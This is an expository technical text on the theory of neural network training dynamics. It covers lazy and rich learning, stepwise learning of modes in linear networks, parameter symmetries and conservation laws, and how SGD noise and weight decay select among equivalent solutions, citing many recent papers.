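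Width affects how far each neuron must move during training, because designers usually divide the output of a wide layer by some power of the number of neurons $N$. Suppose every neuron changes its contribution by $\delta$ in a helpful direction. If the divisor is $\sqrt N$, the output changes by $\sqrt N\,\delta$, so each neuron needs to move by only about $1/\sqrt N$ to change the output by a fixed amount, and this movement goes to zero as the layer gets wider. If the divisor is $N$, the output changes by $\delta$, so each neuron must move by a fixed amount at any width. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, give the example of a network that has to find two hidden directions in the data. Its neurons line up with the two directions when the divisor is $N$ (with the learning rate adjusted to match), but stay near their starting points when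 it is $\sqrt N$.

### Between lazy and rich

The balance between layers matters as well as the overall scale. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the training of linear networks $\hat y=W_2W_1x$ exactly for starting weights that satisfy

$$W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top=\lambda I$$

The number $\lambda$ generalizes $a^2-w^2$ from the example above. It is positive if the outgoing weights are larger and negative if the incoming weights are larger. The solution requires whitened inputs (uncorrelated, with equal variance) and a hidden layer exactly as wide as the input or the output, whichever is smaller.

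When $\lambda$ is near zero, the modes of the task follow S-shaped learning curves, and strong modes come first. When $\lambda$ is large in either direction, every mode approaches its target exponentially at the same rate, $|\lambda|/\tau$, so there is no order. The final hidden layers differ too. A mode of strength $s$ ends up in the hidden similarity matrix with the weight $\sqrt{s^2+\lambda^2/4}-\lambda/2$. For two modes of strengths 3 and 1, this gives:

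| $\lambda$ | Weight of the strong mode | Weight of the weak mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 20.44 | 20.05 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 8.8 |

With large incoming weights, the hidden layer keeps the geometry of the raw inputs. Balanced weights lead to the minimum-weight-norm geometry that Braun and colleagues derived. Large outgoing weights produce a faint but highly structured hidden representation. Dominé and colleagues conclude that a layer becomes specific to the task if it starts with small weights and stays generic if it starts with large ones.

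They also tested whether this structure is useful. After training networks on a hierarchy of living things, they added a new property and trained the networks on it for one item, with the rest of the weights frozen. Networks with zero or positive $\lambda$ extended the property to other items in line with the hierarchy, but those with a generic hidden layer did not.

The shape of a network can override the effect of its starting weights. If a network has more inputs than outputs and very large incoming weights, its hidden layer starts out sensitive to only a few input directions, which are generally not the ones the task needs. The network first learns lazily until it reaches an error that lazy learning cannot remove, then slowly turns its hidden weights in a delayed rich phase. In nonlinear networks, a small change to the incoming weights can also change which inputs activate a neuron. Dominé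 and colleagues therefore do not expect the faint but structured lazy solution to carry over to these networks, where large outgoing weights can instead lead to fast feature learning.

### Why strong modes come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, had already solved the balanced case and explained the order of learning. If the inputs are whitened, the data affect training only through the input-output correlation matrix $\Sigma$, which we can split into modes as $\Sigma=USV^\top$. Gradient flow on the squared error gives

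$$\tau\frac{dW_1}{dt}=W_2^\top(\Sigma-W_2W_1),\qquad \tau\frac{dW_2}{dt}=(\Sigma-W_2W_1)W_1^\top$$

These equations are hard to solve for arbitrary starting weights because the modes interfere with one another. Saxe and colleagues avoided the problem by aligning the weights with the modes from the start:

$$W_1=R\,D\,V^\top,\qquad W_2=U\,D\,R^\top$$

Here $D$ is a diagonal matrix of small numbers and $R$ is any rotation of the hidden layer. Substituting this into the equations shows that $D$ stays diagonal, so each mode evolves on its own. It behaves just like the one-neuron network above, with its strength $s$ in place of the target 1. Because the two layers are balanced, $a=w$ and $a^2+w^2=2u$, and the learned strength $u=aw$ obeys

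$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u)$$

The learning speed now depends on how much the network has already learned. While $u$ is small, it grows exponentially at the rate $2s/\tau$, but from such a low level that nothing seems to happen for a while. Then it rises quickly and levels off at $s$. Integrating the equation gives the time to get from $u_0$ to $u$:

$$t=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{u\,(s-u_0)}{u_0\,(s-u)}$$

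A mode that starts at strength $u_0$ reaches half its final strength $s$ after a time $\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}$. If two modes with $s=3$ and $s=1$ both start at $u_0=0.001$, the strong one takes $\ln(2999)/6\approx1.33\,\tau$ and the weak one takes $\ln(999)/2\approx3.45\,\tau$. When the strong mode is halfway, the weak one has reached only 1.4% of its final strength. At $2\tau$, the strong mode has reached 98% of its final strength and the weak one 5%.

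This order depends on having a hidden layer. In a network with a single weight matrix, $u$ follows $s(1-e^{-t/\tau})$, so every mode is halfway to its final value $s$ at $t = 0.69\,\tau$, regardless of its strength. A two-layer linear network can compute the same functions, but its learning curve is S-shaped because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weights.

Apart from the rotation $R$, the hidden representation of an input has one coordinate per mode, whose size is proportional to $\sqrt u$. A mode the network has not yet learned contributes almost nothing, so inputs that differ only in that mode have nearly the same representation. Learning the mode adds a new direction to the representation.

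Real training starts from random weights, which are not aligned with the modes. Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations in which 32 inputs each had 1,000 properties generated from a five-level tree. The formula roughly matched the learning curves of linear networks that started from small random weights, although competition between modes delayed learning somewhat. It also matched a network with tanh neurons, but they warned that this match probably depends on the task.

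### Broad categories before fine ones

Hierarchical data have strong modes for broad distinctions and weak modes for fine ones. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, used this to explain why children usually learn broad categories first. One of their examples has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Consider a version in which all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). If every item has its own input neuron, the modes are:

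| Mode | Strength | Half learned at (from $u_0=0.001$) |
|---|---|---|
| What all items share | $\sqrt7\approx2.65$ | $1.49\,\tau$ |
| Animal or plant | $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ | $2.15\,\tau$ |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | $3.45\,\tau$ |
| Oak or rose | 1 | $3.45\,\tau$ |

The animal-plant mode is stronger because it accounts for properties of all four items. In the idealized stage where the network has learned only the top two modes, the canary and the salmon have the same hidden representation. The network therefore predicts flying and swimming at half strength for both animals. Saxe and colleagues compare these temporary errors with the false beliefs that children sometimes hold between stages of development.

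An earlier nonlinear network trained on a larger set of plants and animals went through the same stages. It first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. The linear theory reproduces this sequence, so nonlinear neurons are not needed to produce it.

### Plateaus and symmetry

Between these stages, the loss can stay almost constant for a long time. Such a plateau occurs when the weights pass close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. The linear network's weights are at a saddle when it has learned some modes completely and others not at all. Saxe and colleagues noted in 2013 that these networks have no local minima worse than the global one, so gradient descent slows down near saddles but doesn't get trapped in a worse minimum.

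Parameter symmetry explains why there are so many saddles. Two identical neurons receive identical gradients, as in the XOR example, so they stay identical. If they are only nearly identical, training can find the best value for the average of their weights while the difference between them stays small, which brings the network close to a point where the gradient is zero. If separating the neurons would lower the loss, this point is a saddle, and a small initial difference $\delta_0$ grows as $\delta_0e^{\kappa t}$ for some rate $\kappa$. The time to escape is therefore proportional to $\ln(1/\delta_0)$.

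The sign-flip symmetry of a linear or tanh neuron also creates saddles. The flip leaves the neuron's weights unchanged only when they are all zero, and the neuron then receives no gradient. The modes in the linear network start from this saddle.

Researchers can watch neurons separate in teacher-student experiments, where a fixed network (the teacher) provides the targets for another network (the student). *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) describes how Saad and Solla traced a plateau in small networks to an unstable point where every student neuron resembles every teacher neuron equally. The student leaves the plateau when small initial asymmetries grow and its neurons specialize.

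Zhou and colleagues extend this to wide networks with fixed outgoing weights, in which the width $k$ grows in proportion to the number of inputs. They find that the student first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function collectively, before any of its neurons resembles a particular teacher neuron. It can do this because the quadratic part stays the same when the teacher neurons' weight vectors are rotated into one another, so only the higher-order parts can distinguish individual neurons. Zhou and colleagues estimate that specialization takes on the order of $k^r/(\log k)^{r-2}$ training steps, where $r$ is the degree of the activation function's lowest-order part above quadratic. When $r=3$, this is $k^3/\log k$. A network can therefore make substantial progress, and its hidden geometry can change, long before single neurons acquire distinct roles.

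### Neural quadratic forms

Can one theory cover the early stages of learning in many architectures? Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, start from permutation symmetry. They use "neuron" for any interchangeable unit of a layer, including a whole attention head. Put all the weights of a neuron, incoming and outgoing, into one column of a matrix $W$. For a given input $x$, the theorem has three conditions:

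- Reordering the columns of $W$ does not change the output.
- The output is three times continuously differentiable in the weights.
- If all the weights of a neuron are zero, the gradient for that neuron is zero, whatever the other neurons do.

Under these conditions, the output has the form

$$f_x(W)=f_x(0)+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left[WW^\top A(x)\right]+O(\lVert W\rVert^3)$$

The proof expands the output around zero weights. The condition on gradients removes the linear terms and all quadratic terms that involve two different neurons. Each remaining term involves only one neuron, and permutation symmetry forces all neurons to have the same coefficients. These coefficients form the structure matrix $A(x)$, the only place where the architecture enters. (A more general version of the theorem does without the condition on gradients.)

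For a perceptron with one hidden layer, no biases and a smooth activation function with $\sigma(0)=0$, the structure matrix is

$$A(x)=\frac{\sigma'(0)}{2}\begin{pmatrix}0&x\\x^\top&0\end{pmatrix}$$

If neuron $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$ and outgoing weight $a_j$, the output is approximately $\sigma'(0)\sum_ja_j\,w_j^\top x$. This is the output of a two-layer linear network, which helps explain why the linear solution also described tanh neurons.

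An attention head has a value matrix $W_V$, which transforms the input at each position, and a readout vector $v$, as well as its query and key matrices. Only the value and readout blocks of its structure matrix are nonzero, and the output of the layer is approximately

$$f\approx\sum_{\text{heads}}v^\top W_V\,\bar x$$

where $\bar x$ is the average input over all positions. When the queries and keys are close to zero, all attention scores are nearly equal, so the head weights all positions about equally. The queries and keys first appear in terms with four small factors. This suggests that a head learns to average before it learns to select.

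The training equations simplify as well. For $P$ examples with targets $y_\mu$, and with $f_x(0)=0$, gradient flow on the mean squared error gives a closed equation for the matrix $M=WW^\top$:

$$\frac{dM}{dt}=-(HM+MH),\qquad H=\frac4P\sum_{\mu=1}^P(f_\mu-y_\mu)A(x_\mu)$$

The size of $M$ depends on the number of weights per neuron, not the number of neurons. For a perceptron with 20 inputs and one output, $M$ is a 21 × 21 matrix whether the layer has 64 neurons or 64,000.

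If the structure matrices of all examples have the same eigenvectors, the equation becomes simpler still. Let $z_k$ be the diagonal entries of $M$ in the shared basis. Each one measures how far a feature has grown, and

$$\frac{dz_k}{dt}=z_k\Big(r_k-\sum_jC_{kj}z_j\Big)$$

This is the generalized Lotka–Volterra equation, which ecologists use to model competing species. A feature grows at rate $r_k$ while it is small, and the coefficients $C_{kj}$ describe how features limit or support one another. If two features correct the same errors, the one that grows first removes those errors, and the other stops growing. When features do not interact, each follows the same S-shaped curve as a mode of the linear network, with $r=2s$ and $C=2$ in units of $\tau$.

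A feature that starts at size $\epsilon$ takes about $\frac1{r_k}\ln\frac1\epsilon$ to appear. Smaller starting weights therefore spread the steps out, but each mode still takes the same time to rise from 10% to 90%. In the example with $s=3$ and $s=1$, lowering $u_0$ from 0.001 to 0.000001 increases the gap between the half-strength times from $2.12\,\tau$ to $4.42\,\tau$.

### From steps to a power law

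Many small steps can add up to a smooth curve. Suppose the growth rates fall off as $r_k\propto k^{-\alpha_2}$ and the amount of loss that each feature removes falls off as $k^{-\alpha_1}$, with $\alpha_1>1$. By the rescaled time $T=t/\ln(1/\epsilon)$, the network has learned the features with $r_k>1/T$, which are roughly the first $T^{1/\alpha_2}$. Summing the loss from all the others gives

$$\text{remaining loss}\;\propto\;T^{-(\alpha_1-1)/\alpha_2}$$

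Ziyin and colleagues simulated 1,000 features with $\alpha_1=2$ and $\alpha_2=0.8$, for which the predicted exponent is −1.25. The loss followed a power law until no features were left to learn, falling slightly more steeply than predicted because the starting weights were not infinitely small. The law describes loss over time in one training run and does not predict how the final loss depends on the size of the network or the dataset.

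It also requires the right spectrum, which the theory assumes rather than derives. Ziyin and colleagues built such a spectrum into a tanh network by feeding it waves of different frequencies with suitable scales. The loss of this network followed the predicted law, but the loss of a standard tanh network trained on the raw input did not.

### How well does the approximation hold?

In their other tests, Ziyin and colleagues trained networks alongside their quadratic approximations from the same starting weights:

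| Task | Size of starting weights | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Targets generated by a quadratic form | 0.01 | Nearly exact |
| Targets generated by a quadratic form | 0.2 | Visibly worse |
| Odd or even handwritten digits (4,000 images) | 0.01 | Almost identical loss and accuracy |
| Targets generated by a teacher with ordinary random weights | 0.001 | Good for about 100 of 2,000 steps |

The tests with quadratic targets covered perceptrons, convolutional networks and two kinds of attention, each with three training algorithms. These tests favor the theory because the targets have the form it assumes. In the runs with an ordinary teacher, the weights started tiny but had to grow to fit the targets, and the terms that the expansion leaves out grew with them. The theory is therefore mainly about how features begin to form. Ziyin and colleagues also saw plateaus that it does not explain, which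 they attribute to cubic and higher terms.

The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero, where the expansion is taken. Biases and normalization layers can also violate its conditions. Permutation symmetry still holds in ReLU networks, but their early training needs a separate analysis. Alternating gradient flows is one theory of stepwise learning in two-layer networks, and it comes up again below for networks trained on group operations.

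Another limit is that the matrix $M$ describes the directions that a layer as a whole has learned, but not how the neurons divide them up, because $M$ does not change if we rotate the columns of $W$ into one another. To describe that division, we need the higher-order terms, as in the wide teacher-student networks.

### Does training jump between symmetries?

*Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes the broader hypothesis that training consists mainly of jumps from one symmetry group to another. A layer with two identical neurons is in a symmetric state because swapping them leaves all the weights unchanged. The layer can compute only the functions it could compute with one neuron in place of the pair. When the two neurons become different, the symmetry breaks and the network can compute more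 complex functions. Jumps in the opposite direction, which depend on weight decay or noise, make neurons identical again or shrink their weights to zero.

The hypothesis fits well with the distinction between lazy and rich training. In a symmetric state, the gradient has no component in the directions that break the symmetry. Training with the tangent kernel fixed at that state would never move the weights in those directions, so lazy training cannot create the new features.

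To measure symmetry breaking, Ziyin and colleagues compare the weights $\theta$ with their average $\bar\theta$ over all transformations in the group. They count a symmetry as broken when the distance $\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$ exceeds a threshold, which they set between 0.05 and 0.2. In their main experiment, the teacher and student were five-layer tanh networks with 64 neurons per layer. The student started near zero and trained on 300 examples for 50,000 steps without weight decay. The researchers sorted the neurons in the student's first layer by the size of their weights and tracked the 63 distances between neighbors, which started at around 0.0001. The distances crossed the threshold while the loss was falling quickly, not on the plateaus. Runs with quadratic and sine activation functions gave further examples.

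This correlation is a fairly weak test of the hypothesis. If all weights start near zero, the neurons have to grow before the loss can fall, and neurons that grow in different directions move apart. We would therefore expect the loss to fall as the neurons separate even if symmetry were only a side effect. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that symmetry may not be sufficient, since most of their examples also involve regularization or noise, and that some of the phenomena may occur without symmetry.

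These "jumps" become sharp only in the limit as the starting weights approach zero. A network with random starting weights is never exactly in a symmetric state, and gradient descent could not move it out of one if it started there. Training instead breaks an approximate symmetry, and the time at which it breaks depends on the threshold chosen.

Huang and Deng add that specialized neurons do not remove the permutation symmetry of the model. The neurons in a particular trained network have different roles, but across random initializations each neuron may be equally likely to take any role. They therefore say that, in some models, the change from lazy training to feature learning resembles symmetry breaking. Whether there is a sharp transition, and which quantity would reveal it, depends on the model.

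### Stepwise learning without small weights

Most of the theory above assumes small starting weights, which make the network's output negligible at first and let features grow almost independently. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that stepwise learning can also occur with starting weights of ordinary size. The target is a sum of $r$ identical functions, each depending on the input along one of $r$ perpendicular directions. The network has one hidden layer and divides its output by the number of neurons, the scaling that allows features to change during training.

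The network first fits the average of the target, at a time of about $1/r$. At a time of about 1, it fits the quadratic part, which reveals the space that the $r$ directions span. At a time of about $r$, it finds the individual directions from the higher-order parts. These times ignore logarithmic factors. The proof applies to activation functions with $\sigma(-z)=\sigma(z)$ and slightly modifies gradient flow for a short period, but ordinary gradient descent with 250 neurons, 100 inputs and 20 directions went through the same stages.

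The features compete here because, once the network has fitted the average, the sum of its squared weights is nearly fixed, so one feature can grow only if others shrink. Weight first shifts from irrelevant input directions to relevant ones, then from neurons that point between the target directions to neurons that already point roughly along one of them. This competition again follows equations of the Lotka–Volterra type.

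## How do noise and weight decay choose among equivalent solutions?

Weight settings in the same symmetry orbit have the same loss, even though their hidden layers can have very different geometry. Suppose the earlier one-neuron network $y=awx$, with incoming weight $w$ and outgoing weight $a$, has the target $y=x$. The settings $(w,a)=(3,\tfrac13)$ and $(1,1)$ both have zero loss, but the hidden activation $wx$ is three times as large in the first. Where training ends depends on the starting weights, the weight decay and the noise in SGD.

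### What gradient flow keeps constant

Multiplying $w$ by $c$ and $a$ by $1/c$ does not change the loss, so the loss has zero slope in the direction of this change, which is $(w,-a)$:

$$w\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}-a\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=0$$

Under gradient flow, $w^2-a^2$ changes at a rate of −2 times the left-hand side, which is zero. It therefore stays constant for any data, as it did in the earlier one-neuron example. Its value is 8.89 at $(3,\tfrac13)$ and 0 at $(1,1)$, so gradient flow cannot lead from one to the other.

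For two linear layers, the conserved quantity is a matrix:

$$W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top=\text{constant}$$

The exact solutions of Dominé and colleagues cover the case where this matrix is a multiple of the identity. The query and key matrices of an attention head obey a law of the same form, in which $W_Q^\top W_Q-W_K^\top W_K$ is constant.

These laws resemble those given by Noether's theorem in physics, which links continuous symmetries to conserved quantities, but the correspondence is looser here. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every conservation law comes, at least locally, from a symmetry of the loss, but not every symmetry gives a conservation law. A linear network with two hidden neurons has four independent continuous symmetries but only three independent laws, because the rotation of the hidden layer contributes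 none. Since rotations don't affect the similarity matrix, the geometry of the hidden layer still depends on the starting weights.

### How decay and finite steps break the laws

Weight decay of strength $\gamma$ adds $-\gamma\theta$ to the gradient flow. In the one-neuron network, $w^2-a^2$ then shrinks as $e^{-2\gamma t}$. With $\gamma=0.01$, $(w,a)$ moves from $(3,\tfrac13)$ to about $(0.995, 0.995)$. The hidden activation falls to about a third of its initial value, while the output changes by 1%.

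Finite steps have a similar effect if the errors do not vanish. Let $e$ be the target minus the output for one example. After one SGD step without decay, we get exactly

$$w_{\text{new}}^2-a_{\text{new}}^2=(w^2-a^2)(1-\eta^2x^2e^2)$$

If the network can fit every target, $e$ goes to zero and the remaining imbalance stops changing. If the targets contain random noise, the errors persist and the two weights drift toward equal size. The speed of this drift depends heavily on the learning rate and the size of the errors. For $x=1$, a learning rate of 0.01 and a mean squared error of 0.01, each step removes about a millionth of the imbalance, so the conservation law can be nearly exact over a training run. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a mean squared error of 1, each step removes a hundredth, which can make the law useless.

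Noise alone does not cause this drift. Every batch's gradient, like the full gradient, has no component along the orbit, so each step is tangent to the curve on which $w^2-a^2$ is constant. But because the step is straight, it ends slightly off the curve.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, worked out both effects for three common families of symmetry. Here $g$ is the gradient for the weights in question:

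| Symmetry | Where it occurs | Constant under gradient flow | Rate of change with decay and finite steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant | Weights before a softmax | Sum of the weights, $s$ | $-\gamma s$ |
| Scaling all weights | Weights before a normalization layer | $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ | $-2\gamma\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\eta\lVert g\rVert^2$ |
| Scaling in and out oppositely | ReLU and linear neurons | $D=\lVert w\rVert^2-\lVert a\rVert^2$ | $-2\gamma D+\eta(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\lVert g_a\rVert^2)$ |

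(A normalization layer rescales a neuron's weighted sums to a fixed spread, which cancels the size of its incoming weights. Biases count as incoming weights.) The formulas matched the measured quantities almost perfectly when Kunin and colleagues trained VGG-16, a large image classifier. However, the formulas in the last two rows need the gradient sizes recorded during training, so they explain how the quantities changed but can't predict the changes in advance.

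Breaking a conservation law can also change how well a network learns. With a normalization layer, each step makes the weights longer, because the gradient is perpendicular to them, and longer weights turn less for a given step. Tanaka and Kunin (2021), in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, showed that this acts like an optimizer that reduces its step size after large gradients. When they removed this effect by resetting the length of the weights after each step, accuracy barely changed at a learning rate of about 0.001 but fell at about 0.03.

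Nguyen and Montúfar trained a language model using SGD with a constant step size. They found that the attention laws could hold approximately while the loss fell, but deteriorated for some groups of weights in long runs.

### The entropic loss

We can describe the effect of finite steps as an extra term in the loss. One gradient step moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L$. Gradient flow for the same time $\eta$ moves them by

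$$-\eta\nabla L+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla^2L\,\nabla L+O(\eta^3)$$

because the gradient changes along the way. ($\nabla^2L$ is the matrix of second derivatives.) To make the flow land where the step lands, we have to cancel the second term. Adding $\frac\eta4\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$ to the loss does this, since its gradient is $\frac\eta2\nabla^2L\,\nabla L$. SGD takes such a step on the loss $L_B$ of each random batch $B$, and averaging over the batches gives the entropic loss:

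$$F=L+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb E_B\lVert\nabla L_B\rVert^2$$

*Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) uses this name by analogy with physics, where entropy can produce forces that energy alone does not explain. Earlier researchers had derived the same expression and called it a "modified loss".

The penalty is the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the batch gradients around it. At a minimum of the loss, the full gradient is zero, so only the variance remains. Among solutions that fit equally well, the penalty is therefore lowest where the gradient varies least from batch to batch.

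A symmetry transformation leaves the loss alone but changes this penalty. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$, the incoming gradients shrink by $c$ and the outgoing gradients grow by $c$. The neuron's part of the penalty becomes

$$\frac\eta4\left(\frac{\mathbb E\lVert g_w\rVert^2}{c^2}+c^2\,\mathbb E\lVert g_a\rVert^2\right)$$

This has a single minimum, where the two terms are equal. More generally, Ziyin and colleagues prove that the penalty, together with weight decay, breaks every continuous symmetry that changes the length of the weight vector. Permutation and sign-flip symmetries survive, and rotation symmetries can too.

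When Ziyin and colleagues reduced the learning rate $\eta$ of an image classifier after 100 passes through the data, its gradients grew. This is evidence for the penalty, since the theory predicts larger gradients when a smaller $\eta$ weakens it. A second reduction had little effect, which they attribute to the learning rate already being small.

The formula omits terms of order $\eta^2$, which matter at large learning rates, and it describes the average push on the weights but not their random motion. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) analyzes the motion under SGD more directly and reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that, for a broad class of continuous symmetries, the symmetry directions contain a unique attracting point where the gradient noise balances, regardless of the starting weights.

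### Balanced gradients or balanced norms

Weight decay makes a neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors equally long, whereas noise makes their gradients equally large. The two conditions are the same in the one-neuron network with a single input, but they differ when the neuron has more inputs than outputs.

Suppose there are 81 independent inputs with mean zero and variance 1, and the target is the first input plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. At the minimum of the loss, the neuron's incoming weight is $w$ for the first input and zero for the others. But all 81 incoming weights receive noisy gradients, with a total expected square of $81a^2\sigma^2$, compared with $w^2\sigma^2$ for the outgoing weight $a$. These are equal when $w=9a$. Since $aw=1$, this gives $w=3$ and $a=\tfrac13$, which is the same setting that weight decay pulled toward (1, 1).

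With both forces present, the end point satisfies

$$\eta\left(\mathbb E\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\mathbb E\lVert g_a\rVert^2\right)=2\gamma\left(\lVert w\rVert^2-\lVert a\rVert^2\right)$$

In the example, if $2\gamma=\eta\sigma^2$, the weights end at about (2.53, 0.40). Here the learning rate, the weight decay and the noise set the scale of the hidden activation, although none of them is part of the task.

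The same equation holds between whole layers of a deep ReLU network if we add up the weights and gradients of each layer. Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on images of digits, with targets from a fixed teacher network. The gradients became more balanced as the penalty fell, but the balance was not clearly related to the training loss. This fits the theory, in which the balance depends on position within an orbit.

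### Neurons that merge or vanish

Noise and weight decay can also reduce the number of distinct neurons. SGD cannot leave the symmetric states from the previous section, in which two neurons are identical or, if the activation function is zero at zero, a neuron's weights and bias are all zero. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) calls sets of such states invariant sets. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2023) explains them by mirror symmetry. Swapping two neurons reflects the weights across the surface where they are identical, and on that surface the gradient has no component pointing away from it.

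Weight decay pulls weights toward the mirror because moving them straight onto it brings them closer to zero. If two neurons have weight vectors $u$ and $v$, replacing both with the average $(u+v)/2$ puts them on the mirror and reduces the sum of squares by $\tfrac12\lVert u-v\rVert^2$. Ziyin proves that, with strong enough decay, every minimum lies on the mirror. A finite strength is enough because the loss is the same on both sides of the mirror. Near the mirror, the loss therefore changes only with the square of the distance from it, as the decay penalty does. Ordinary linear regression has no such mirror, and decay shrinks its weights without making them exactly zero.

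In a linear network, weight decay of strength $\gamma$ lowers the final strength of a mode from $s$ to $s-\gamma$, or to zero if $s\le\gamma$. With a decay of 1.5, for example, a mode of strength 3 ends at 1.5 and a mode of strength 1 ends at 0. The hidden layer loses the weak mode's direction, so its activations have a lower rank.

Noise can do the same without any decay. Imagine multiplying a number repeatedly by 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. Its expected value stays the same, but one factor of each kind multiplies it by 0.75, so a typical sequence shrinks toward zero. The distance from a symmetric state behaves in a similar way, because the noise in that direction is proportional to the distance itself. Chen and colleagues prove that a mode of a linear network collapses to zero if

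$$s<\frac{\eta\zeta^2}{2}$$

where $\zeta$ is the amplitude of the gradient noise. They assume balanced starting weights aligned with the modes and noise with a convenient structure. In this setting, noise sets a minimum strength for learnable modes just as decay does. SGD can even settle at a saddle or a local maximum of the loss.

Chen and colleagues found this kind of collapse in two large image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, trained with the smooth GELU in place of ReLU. Many layers ended up with large clusters of neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights were nearly identical. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct neurons. So did a longer initial phase at a high learning rate, which also raised test accuracy after the rate dropped. Smaller batches make training noisier and should cause more collapse, but the number of distinct neurons depended on batch size in a complicated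 way.

Ziyin tested the role of symmetry more directly, although in much simpler models. Without weight decay, large learning rates produced sparse solutions in a linear regression with a rescaling symmetry and low-rank solutions in a matrix factorization. The sparsity and low rank disappeared when Ziyin removed the symmetry.

### Noise that spreads along the orbit

In *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026) study how symmetry affects which function a network ends up computing. They use Langevin dynamics instead of SGD. Langevin dynamics is gradient flow with added random noise of equal strength in every direction. After a long time, the probability of a function depends on its loss and on the volume of weight settings that compute it. At equal loss, functions with a larger volume are more likely, just as seven is the most likely total of two dice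 because the most combinations produce it.

The difficulty is that scaling symmetries make these volumes infinite. Portilheiro and colleagues therefore add weak weight decay, divide out the growth that all functions share, and let the decay go to zero. The logarithm of the remaining relative volume is the renormalized entropy. It has different effects in different networks:

- In the one-neuron network, every function has the same relative volume, so there is no bias.
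- In a network with two square linear layers, the entropy favors functions that are close to low rank.
- In ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers, the function that is zero everywhere can take over completely, because a layer of inactive neurons leaves the other weights free to wander. Portilheiro and colleagues call this neural heat death.

In 512 simulated runs of the last case, on a network with three hidden layers and no weight decay, the probability of a zero output rose toward one even though the loss increased.

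The batch noise in SGD has no component along the orbit, and its interaction with finite steps drives the weights to a balanced point. Langevin noise also pushes along the orbit, so in the one-neuron network the two weights wander ever farther from balance while the distribution of their product settles. So noise does not always lead to a balanced representation. If Portilheiro and colleagues lower the noise to zero before the weight decay, they recover the minimum-norm solutions instead. Their proof that their limit describes training without any decay covers only networks built from products of single weights, and they leave SGD to future work.

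### A theorem on perfectly aligned networks

If noise selects one point in each orbit, could two different networks end up with the same representation? The Platonic representation hypothesis is the conjecture that large models come to represent the world in similar ways even when their architectures and data differ. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, prove an extreme version for what they call an embedded deep linear network:

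$$f(x)=M_{\text{out}}\,W_D\cdots W_1\,M_{\text{in}}\,Zx$$

Only the matrices $W_i$ are trainable. The fixed invertible matrices $M_{\text{in}}$ and $M_{\text{out}}$ represent the rest of a larger network, and $Z$ the form in which the network receives the data, such as images instead of captions. The target is $y=Vx+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $x$.

The theorem applies to two such networks with different depths, widths, fixed matrices and views, provided each is wide enough to represent $V$. If each network is at a solution with the smallest gradient penalty among those with the lowest loss, then every hidden layer of one network has the same similarity matrix as every hidden layer of the other, up to an overall scale.

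Almost no minima of the ordinary loss have this property, because linear layers have the invertible-matrix symmetry, which can stretch the hidden geometry almost at will. The proof shows how the penalty removes this freedom:

1. Apply the symmetry $W_i\to GW_i$, $W_{i+1}\to W_{i+1}G^{-1}$ for an invertible matrix $G$. The penalty is at its minimum only if the gradients of the two layers balance in every hidden direction.

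2. At a minimum of the loss, the errors are just the noise $\varepsilon$, which is independent of the input. The averages over activations and over errors therefore separate, and the balance becomes
$$\mathbb E[hh^\top]\;\propto\;\mathbb E[gg^\top]$$
where $h$ is the hidden activation vector and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$. (The canonical representation hypothesis makes a similar claim about networks in general.)

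3. Write $h=Ax$, where $A$ combines everything before the layer, and let $B$ combine everything after it. Then $BA=V$, and $g$ is proportional to $B^\top\varepsilon$. With $\Sigma_x=\mathbb E[xx^\top]$ and $\Sigma_\varepsilon=\mathbb E[\varepsilon\varepsilon^\top]$, the balance becomes
$$A\Sigma_xA^\top\;\propto\;B^\top\Sigma_\varepsilon B$$

4. Together with $BA=V$, this determines $A$ up to a rotation and a scale. The similarity of two inputs is
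$$h(x)^\top h(x')\;\propto\;x^\top\Sigma_x^{-1/2}\left(\bar V^\top\bar V\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_x^{-1/2}x',\qquad \bar V=\Sigma_\varepsilon^{1/2}V\Sigma_x^{1/2}$$

The final formula contains only the statistics of the data. The layer number, the fixed matrices and the view $Z$ have all dropped out.

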